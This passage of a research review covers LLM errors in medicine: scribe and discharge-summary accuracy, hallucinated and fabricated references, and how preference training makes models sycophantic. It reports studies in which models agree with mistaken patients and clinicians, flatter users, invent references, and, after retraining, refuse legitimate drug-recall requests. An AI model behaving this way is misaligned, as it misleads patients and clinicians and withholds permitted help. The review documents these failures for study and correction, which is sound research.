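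Asgari and colleagues started from existing transcripts. Verma and colleagues used software to transcribe simulated intensive care rounds, but people reviewed the transcripts before the models received them. This review removed transcription error, which is likely to be large on real rounds, where several people may speak at once, interruptions are common and other teams may be talking nearby.

Verma and colleagues tested two models on the corrected transcripts of five simulated cases. They broke each case into clinical elements, such as a finding or a change of medication, and three physicians judged whether the note handled each element correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 69% right, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 80% right. Across both models, 15.5% of elements were missing, 7.2% were partly wrong and 2.6% were additions that the transcript did not support. Omissions were again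 far more common than unsupported additions. The test was small, and the researchers had also used one of the five cases to develop the prompt.

A scribe in daily use works from an unreviewed transcript, so with the same model and consultations it would probably make more errors than these studies found. Newer models may offset some of that difference, but tests on clean transcripts can't show how much.

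### Hospital summaries and ward records

Discharge summaries are written from existing text, so they avoid speech recognition errors, but that text is much longer than a consultation. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares the narratives that physicians and an LLM wrote for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2019 and 2022. Each narrative received two reviews from a group of 22 senior physicians, who did not know whether a physician or the LLM had written it. They scored potential harm from 0 to 7, where 4 or more meant potential for permanent harm.

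| Mean result | LLM | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Harm score per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm score per summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |

The LLM made about 60% more errors than the physicians, but its typical error was no worse than theirs. Serious errors were rare in both groups, with six by the LLM and five by physicians scoring 4 or more for harm. When whole summaries were scored, the LLM's average harm score was over twice the physicians', though still below 1. Only one whole summary, written by the LLM, scored 4 or more.

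The reviewers showed no significant preference for either set. They apparently accepted less complete and less accurate text because it was shorter and easier to follow. This may be reasonable when the extra errors are mild, but it means that doctors' satisfaction with a summary is a poor guide to how many errors it contains. The error count of 2.91 combines inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, so it is not a hallucination rate. The lower score for comprehensiveness suggests that omissions contributed to the difference in error counts.

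*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the San Francisco model as GPT-4 and reports a similar comparison with newer models. The study used the records of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. The November 2025 versions of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp received each patient's early notes and wrote the record of the senior physician's first ward round. Three emergency physicians compared these records with the originals without knowing which was which. They scored five aspects from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25.

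DeepSeek had the highest average score at 24.14, compared with 23.86 for the physicians and 23.30 for GPT-5.1. Average harm scores were below 1 in all three groups and did not differ significantly, but both models produced significantly more high-harm records than the physicians did. A hospital that chose by average score would therefore pick DeepSeek and get more high-harm records than it would from physicians.

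A senior physician's record includes a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a prognosis as well as a summary, so the models had to decide what should happen next for patients they could not examine. Their high-harm records therefore should not be treated simply as copying errors. The study also covers only one type of emergency at one hospital. Still, the pattern from San Francisco persists with newer models: the text reads as well as a physician's, but more of the few dangerous documents come from the model.

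### Recall and reasoning

In a test of 11 models, the four with specialised medical training hallucinated more often than the seven general-purpose ones. The median share of responses free of hallucinations was 51.3% for the specialised models and 76.6% for the general-purpose models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, and over 97% when prompted to reason step by step.

The test used seven tasks from Med-HALT, a benchmark intended to provoke medical hallucinations. Three are reasoning tasks in which the model has to assess a suggested answer that may be wrong, detect that none of the options is correct, or identify a nonsensical question. The other four test recall of the medical literature, for instance by having the model supply an article's title from its ID number in the PubMed database.

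Differences in size and age could explain much of the gap between the specialised and general-purpose models, so the results do not establish that medical training does harm. The specialised models included small ones built on LLaMA, an early open model, while the general-purpose group included some of the strongest models of 2025. A fair test would compare the same model before and after medical training. The results do show that a medical label does not guarantee a model's accuracy.

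Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This seems to conflict with the recall theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which models make false statements about facts that appear rarely or never in their training data.

The two are compatible because they concern different situations. In the same project, clinically trained annotators checked what models wrote about 20 published hospital cases. The models received the case description and had to put events in order, interpret test results or suggest a diagnosis. The description contained most of the facts they needed, so there was little opportunity for recall to fail. One GPT-4o timeline, for example, placed findings from a clinic visit and from the emergency department at the wrong points. More medical knowledge would not have corrected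 that error, and the singleton bound does not cover the order of events in a supplied record.

The exact share of reasoning errors is uncertain because assigning a cause to an error requires judgment. In the exercise with the 20 cases, annotators' agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.27 on an index from 0 to 1. Three annotators read that GPT-4o timeline, and each objected to something different. One objected that it left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which counts as an omission under this report's definitions.

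### Fabricated references

References test recall more directly, because a chatbot that doesn't search the web has to reconstruct the authors, title, journal and year from its training. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and looked up all 115 references. They checked separately whether each publication existed and whether its details were right. A reader can usually find a real paper despite a wrong page number, but an invented one wastes the reader's time and may lend the claim false authority.

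The largest recent check is an audit of five chatbots that BMJ Open published in April 2026. The researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers. They found 49.6% problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots refused only two questions.

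These figures are limited evidence about chatbots in 2026 for two reasons. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of *generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), the researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They also used the free versions available in February 2025, which are older than both models in the poisoning study.

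In the Straits Times article *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, the data scientist Carsten Eickhoff accepts that the wording probably raised the error rates but argues that the conditions resemble ordinary use, since few people phrase health questions carefully. This is only partly convincing, because careless wording differs from wording designed to mislead. His stronger point is that people mostly ask open-ended questions, and the experts rated 32% of the answers to those highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions.

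"Problematic" is also broader than "false". Eickhoff's example is a question about which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. A good answer has to challenge the premise, and a chatbot that doesn't may be going along with the user as well as getting facts wrong. For ordinary requests for medical advice, the share of problematic answers is smaller but still substantial. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama) of answers were problematic.

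(Press accounts of the audit disagree about Grok. According to The Straits Times, 58% of its answers were problematic to some degree. A press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, calls the same 58% highly problematic. The first reading is more plausible, because the chatbots did not differ significantly overall.)

For the closed questions, the researchers also asked each chatbot for ten scientific references. According to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, the chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, and the median completeness score was 40%. None produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. The errors included wrong authors, dead links and papers that did not exist.

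A reference to a real paper loses points for completeness if it omits an author, so these numbers do not mean that the chatbots invented 60% of their references. A perfect list of ten is also a very strict standard. If a chatbot got each reference right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of its lists would be perfect.

Newer models still invent references. In the rosacea study, the share of references that did not exist ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful than giving correct ones but much safer than giving false ones. Rosacea is a narrow topic, so these ranges may not hold for other areas of medicine.

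Some evidence suggests that repetition helps chatbots reproduce references accurately, although references seemed to fit the recall theory poorly. In a comparison of six chatbots, references on heavily cited topics contained fewer errors. A reference may need to appear many times in a model's training data before the model can reproduce every detail, and most medical papers attract little attention. The two chatbots with web search did better than the four without it, but the better of the two scored only 51%.

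### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The studies count different things:

| Source | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a note | 1.47% hallucinated |
| Verma and colleagues | Clinical element | 2.6% unsupported additions |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Discharge summary | 2.91 errors of all kinds |
| CIDRAP, on the BMJ Open audit | Answer | 49.6% problematic |
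| *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* | Reference | 10.0–58.3% fabricated, for two models |

A rate per sentence depends on the length of the text as well as the number of errors. If a 60-sentence note contains the same two false statements as a 30-sentence note, its hallucination rate is half as high, although the patient is no safer. Similarly, small talk in a transcript lowers the omission rate per transcript sentence.

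Converting a rate from one unit to another requires information that studies often leave out. If each of $n$ sentences has an independent probability $p$ of being a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The notes in Asgari and colleagues' experiments averaged about 29 sentences. With $p = 0.0147$, the formula gives about 35% of notes with at least one error. But the errors were not spread evenly, since more than a quarter came from a single experiment. When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls in fewer notes. The true share is therefore probably below 35%, but the sentence rate alone isn't enough to calculate it.

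Definitions also differ, and the two sets of judge instructions described earlier gave very different rates for the same notes. Verma and colleagues used one list of elements for both models and added each model's inventions to it. A model presumably got credit for leaving out something that only the other had invented, so its accuracy depended partly on what the other model invented.

A chatbot's accuracy when tested alone can differ greatly from the accuracy of people using it. The Straits Times reports on a study in Nature Medicine in which chatbots alone reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, while people who consulted them did so less than 35% of the time. Both figures could be correct, but a hospital or patient who saw only the first would greatly overestimate how often people using a chatbot reach the right answer.

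Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because the same reviewers apply the same definition to the same patients. The LLM's discharge summaries averaged 2.91 errors, which can be compared with the physicians' 1.82 but not with Asgari and colleagues' results, which come to 4.2 hallucinations and omissions per note. Comparing the two studies would suggest that summarising a hospital stay is easier than summarising a GP visit, but the difference could just as well come from how closely the reviewing doctors checked the text.

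## How models learn to agree with the user

The leading explanation for sycophancy is preference training. Failures of recall or copying don't explain it, because the model has the same facts whether or not the user has suggested an answer.

### From ratings to rewards

Preference training usually relies on a reward model, which imitates people's judgments by giving each reply a score, called its reward. Developers train it on many human choices between two replies to the same request. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often people choose one reply over the other:

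$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

When two replies have equal rewards, people are expected to choose each one half the time. When the rewards differ by 0.5, they are expected to choose the higher-scoring reply about 62% of the time. If raters favour agreeable replies over more accurate ones, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself, and the LLM trained on those rewards then learns to agree.

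Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreement in hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons between replies from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

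In a second experiment, Claude 2's reward model scored replies to 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, it compared a persuasive reply that endorsed it with replies that corrected it. The model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less often as the misconceptions got harder.

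These raters were judging someone else's misconception and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect the difficulty of spotting a well-argued falsehood more than a liking for flattery. Raters without medical training would have the same difficulty with a persuasive answer about treatment. The test was hard, though, because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts.

During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes more often. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. These results support their conclusion that human preferences are one of several causes of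 sycophancy.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined hh-rlhf and two other datasets of human preferences between replies. An LLM judge scored how much each reply validated the user's claim. The table compares the chosen replies with the rejected ones.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
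|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user was right. In hh-rlhf, the gap in favor of the more agreeable reply was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the gap was 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

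This is good evidence against the idea that raters everywhere simply like flattery. It doesn't show that the data are harmless, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on them. They point out that if most of the claims users make are valid, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favor agreement. Feedback from doctors might well have this effect, since doctors are usually right about their patients.

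### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A weak preference in the data can also produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens. In an idealised version of preference training, the trained model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

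Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength of the pull back to the starting model is $\beta$. During training, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to its original behaviour. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so 0.25 here is 4 in their notation.)

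Suppose the woman taking ramipril tells a chatbot that her cough must be an infection. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. The agreeing answer has a reward advantage of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answer by $e^{0.5/0.25}=e^2$, or about 7.39, relative to the correction. The new probability of agreement is

$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.3\times 7.39+0.7}\approx 0.76$$

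Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward advantage of 0.5 means that raters chose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time. This mild preference is enough to turn a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees. With a stronger pull toward the original model, at $\beta=1$, agreement would rise only to 41%. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed just 1% of the time, agreement would rise to about 7% at $\beta=0.25$. The danger is greatest when the original model often gives both answers, as it might for a diagnosis based on a short history.

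More generally, agreement rises exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. If $A$ is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, the change in the probability of agreement is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\!\left(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

In the example, the covariance is $0.3\times0.7\times(7.39-1)$, or 1.34, and $Z$ is 2.92. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives 0.46, the rise from 30% to 76%.

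Stronger optimisation can reduce agreement. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the average reward for each kind of answer. When the penalty is weak, the few answers with the highest rewards dominate. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time before training. Every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, nine in ten corrections get 0, and the tenth, which is unusually clear and kind, gets 3. With a strong penalty ($\beta=10$), agreement rises slightly, to 31%. With a weak one ($\beta=0.25$), it falls below 1%, because training heavily favours the best corrections. Effects like this may help to explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

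### Tests and a proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using general knowledge questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct them, and public reward models scored the replies. The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

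The researchers then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the kept replies agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning.

The 30–40% figure is rough. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and a reward model may give an encouraging tone a higher score. In one sample prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing is harmless. The reward models were also small (at most 7 billion parameters), and commercial ones may behave differently.

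The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the ramipril example, $\lambda$ is $0.25\times\ln 7.39$, or 0.5. This cancels the reward advantage exactly, so agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty alters the result of ordinary preference training as little as possible while preventing the increase. It does not remove the agreement that was there at the start.

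They did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several replies. A harder problem for medicine is that training would need to identify which beliefs are false. That is easy for the question about muscle and fat, but if a doctor says "I think it's pneumonia", checking the belief requires knowing the patient's true diagnosis. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict doctors who are right.

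Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because asking raters which reply is better inevitably rewards agreement. Cheng proposes asking them what is wrong with a reply instead. This may be useful, but Cheng reports no experiments, and the near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that preference data need not favour agreement much.

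### AI judges, user profiles and the GPT-4o update

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rules that emphasised each value, and separately on rules that favoured its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The effect is modest, even though they had selected values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

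A model can also become more agreeable without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. However, a medical chatbot that stores information about its patients would add similar context to their questions.

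OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because it agreed with users too readily. The company completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

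Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was not very reassuring, because a sycophantic model is good at winning approval. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote the request rates the answer, as with thumbs-up ratings, because that person may share the mistake in the request.

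### Kinds of sycophancy

The following invented examples show four kinds of sycophancy that a medical chatbot might exhibit.

| Kind | The user's message | A sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding to pressure | "I don't think it's the ramipril. Are you sure?" | Apologises and blames an infection |
| Accepting a false premise | "Which antibiotic will clear my ramipril cough?" | Recommends an antibiotic |
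| Complying with an illogical request | "Write a leaflet on why adrenaline is safer than epinephrine." | Writes it, although both names refer to the same drug |
| Flattering | "I worked out that it's an infection. What do you think of my reasoning?" | Calls the reasoning excellent |

Yielding to a user's challenge and accepting a false premise need separate tests. A model can yield only after it has given an answer, so a test with single questions will miss it. When Sharma and colleagues challenged Claude 1.3's answers, the model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To test for false premises, they asked models to analyse famous poems but named the wrong poet in the request. The models often repeated the wrong name, even though they could identify the real poet when asked directly. These models are long out of date, but the tests still illustrate the difference between the two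 behaviours.

An illogical request may not express a belief, because the user may not have noticed the problem. A model can also flatter a user without misstating any medical fact. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced, which could be dangerous if that is a diagnosis or a treatment plan. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes grading sycophantic replies by severity as well as by kind. This makes sense in medicine, where the same compliment can be harmless or encourage someone to stop taking a necessary drug.

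### Whether the kinds share one internal cause

Researchers look for a shared cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations for replies that show a behaviour and subtract the average for replies that don't. The difference is a "direction" associated with that behaviour. If adding it to the activations makes the behaviour more common, the direction probably helps cause it.

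Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for agreement with correct claims, agreement with incorrect claims, and praise. They used questions about simple facts and sums, including one where the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and kept only those the model answered correctly when worded neutrally. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Praise had a separate direction throughout. Strengthening or weakening one behaviour had little effect on the other two. Smaller Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

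So the model's activations differ depending on whether it endorses a mistake or a fact, even when the replies look alike. This is evidence against a single, overactive tendency to agree. But the examples were very simple, and the researchers themselves had added the praise to the replies.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared how models yield to users on facts and on opinions. They trained a simple classifier to recognise factual yielding from a model's activations, then tested it on opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B and from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two kinds of yielding therefore seem to share much of their internal basis in Gemma but little in Llama.

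*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that different social pressures act through different pathways inside the model, and that flattery and appeals to status are the strongest triggers of sycophancy. This matters in medicine because a doctor's message often carries status.

The different kinds of sycophancy therefore probably do not share a single internal cause, at least not in every model. They could still have a common origin in training, since one reward for agreement could strengthen several mechanisms at once. None of these experiments used clinical conversations, and the comparisons of internal directions did not include illogical requests. A developer who has reduced flattery should still test separately for yielding and the other kinds of sycophancy.

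### When a model should change its answer

When a clinician has information that the model lacks, Bayes' rule describes how far the model's answer should move:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{diagnosis is right})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{diagnosis is wrong})}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a model estimates a 20% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A doctor who has examined the patient then says, "I think it's pneumonia." If doctors say this about 80% of similar patients who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't, the statement is four times as likely when the diagnosis is right. This makes the odds even, so the model should raise its estimate to 50%, but it would be sycophantic to treat the diagnosis as settled.

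If the doctor then asks "Are you sure?" without adding anything, the probability should stay at about 50%. A report of crackles in the left lung could justify a further increase, but not if the doctor's opinion was based on those crackles, because the model would be counting the same evidence twice.

What the user knows better than the model is mostly facts about the patient. If the woman with the cough says that it began before she started ramipril, the model should take this seriously, because she experienced the cough herself and the timing makes the drug a less likely cause. If she says that ramipril never causes a cough, the model should correct her. Both statements make an infection seem more likely, but only the first is a good reason for the model to change its answer.

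Sharma and colleagues call the question of how far a model should defer to the user "nuanced". Their challenge, "Are you sure?", avoids most of the difficulty because it contains almost no medical information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each claim's validity before judging the reply, with a separate category for personal experiences that nobody else can verify. They also count a strong challenge to a valid claim as an error. A clinical test can go further by giving the model the same examination findings as the doctor. The doctor's opinion then adds much less information, so a large shift towards a wrong diagnosis is much harder to justify.

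## Agreement with mistaken clinicians and patients

A test of sycophancy is most convincing when the model is certainly able to give the right answer. If it then writes something false at a user's request, the error can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

*When helpfulness backfires* applies this idea to drug names. Tylenol and acetaminophen (paracetamol), for example, are the same drug. Earlier work had shown that all five models in the study could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. The researchers picked 50 drugs, from very common to less common, and asked each model to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead.

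GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

The researchers then added to the request that the models could refuse. GPT-4 refused 32 letters and GPT-4o 31, but the change had little effect on the Llama models. When the researchers also added a reminder to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 letters and explained that the names meant the same drug. Llama3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini 31. Llama3-8B's unexplained refusals rose from one to 33. Refusing without an explanation prevents the false letter but leaves the user unaware of the mistake.

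Permitting the model to refuse is more practical than giving it a reminder. The researchers point out that a reminder works only if its writer already knows which fact the user will get wrong.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B further on 300 of these requests, each paired with a suitable refusal. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. GPT-4o mini gave the right reason in 79 of its refusals, and Llama3-8B in 70. Both models also improved on requests that treated a writer and the writer's pseudonym as two people, so they had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

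The retrained models' scores on ten benchmarks of general and medical knowledge barely changed. But when the researchers tried 20 legitimate requests, ten of which concerned real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. The researchers consider this a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals, but it still seems like a lot of refusals. A likely cause is that all 300 training examples were requests the models should refuse, so none taught them when to comply.

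The recalls also show that a manufacturing fault can make one company's product unsafe while the generic version remains safe, so the original request was less absurd than it looks. The letter was false because no such fault existed, but a model that refuses to write any such letter will sometimes block a true warning.

### Repeated challenges

A user can also keep objecting to a correct answer. Kim and colleagues gave their ten models 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 PubMedQA questions about biomedical research, each with a yes, no or maybe answer. After each first answer, another model played the user and objected four times. The first objection expressed mild confusion, the second repeated a misconception, the third offered a personal anecdote and the fourth expressed open doubt about the AI.

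Resistance after objection $t$ is the share of cases in which the model has not yet changed its answer:

$$R(t)=\frac{\text{cases with no change of answer up to objection } t}{\text{all cases}}$$

Counting changed answers at the end of the conversation gives only $1-R(4)$, which doesn't show when the answers changed. An older measure, Turn of Flip, is the number of the objection at which the model first changes its answer, or 5 if it never does, averaged over all cases. Suppose Model A keeps every diagnosis through two objections and drops them all at the third, while Model B drops a fifth of its original diagnoses at each of the four objections. Both have an average Turn of Flip of 3. But Model A's Resistance is 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, while Model B's is 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, so Model A is safer for up to two objections and Model B is safer after that.

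The two measures are closely related, since

$$\text{average Turn of Flip}=1+R(1)+R(2)+R(3)+R(4)$$

Readers can therefore calculate the average from the Resistance figures, but not the Resistance figures from the average. The table gives Resistance for six of the ten models.

| Model | Diagnosis, after 1 objection | Diagnosis, after 4 | PubMedQA, after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% | 38.5% |
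| o3-mini | 98.3% | 85.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 14.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more than half of its diagnoses when the user expressed only mild confusion. The diagnostic performance of the Gemini models and OpenAI's reasoning models generally fell most when the user offered a personal anecdote.

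Most models changed their answers much more often on PubMedQA, even though its questions have definite answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a short list of options makes a model's uncertainty more salient. The scoring may also contribute, because moving from "yes" to "maybe" counts as a changed answer, whereas a model can express doubt about a diagnosis without contradicting it.

Resistance also doesn't account for whether the first answer was right, so Kim and colleagues compared correct and wrong first answers separately on PubMedQA. By the fourth objection, GPT-5 had abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. They conclude that models are more confident in defending wrong answers. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stick with it. If "maybe" was usually wrong, this habit alone would lower the share of wrong answers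 they abandoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones.

The four objections include no neutral follow-up question, so it is hard to tell how many answers would have changed without any pressure.

### Patients with mistaken beliefs

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) included that comparison. They gave nine models 1,391 cases written in the patient's voice, and each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then pressed a belief over three turns without adding symptoms. In different runs, the patient named a wrong diagnosis close to the right one, an unrelated disease, an unrelated organ, or a disease that does not exist, such as "Avernex syndrome". The invented disease appeared only in the patient's claim, not in the facts of the case.

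Models adopted a patient's wrong diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations when it was close to the correct one, and in 23.2% on average across close, unrelated and invented diseases. Most models accepted the more distant diagnoses less often, but still more often than they would if they weighed the patient's belief against the evidence. Gemma-3-27B accepted the invented disease half the time, and four of the seven open-weight models accepted it more often than a real but unrelated one, possibly because an invented disease has no known symptoms that could conflict with the case. The two newest commercial models did far better, with GPT-5.6 Luna accepting the invented disease in 2.8% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 never accepting it.

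Models agreed most often with patients who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors, adopting the patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations. For the other three types of patient, who cited online research, other chatbots or fear of the diagnosis, the averages ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%. This is hard to fix because people with rare diseases do often wait years for a diagnosis, and a model trained to discount such accounts would fail the patients who are right.

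When the simulated patient voiced mild doubt without suggesting an alternative, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. A neutral question changed it much less often for most models. Models changed even diagnoses to which they had given their top confidence rating. MedGemma-27B changed 1.9% of these after neutral questions and 26.7% after mild doubt, and Llama-3.1-8B changed 93.5% after mild doubt.

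Counting only the adopted beliefs understates the damage, because in another 19.5% of conversations the model moved to a third diagnosis that neither it nor the patient had originally favoured. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a close wrong belief in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. Some of these changes reflected general instability, since it also abandoned 19.5% of its most confident diagnoses after neutral questions, but the cause matters little to a patient if the model drops the right diagnosis. On the cases from MedQA, the exam set, a close wrong belief lowered the models' accuracy by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points.

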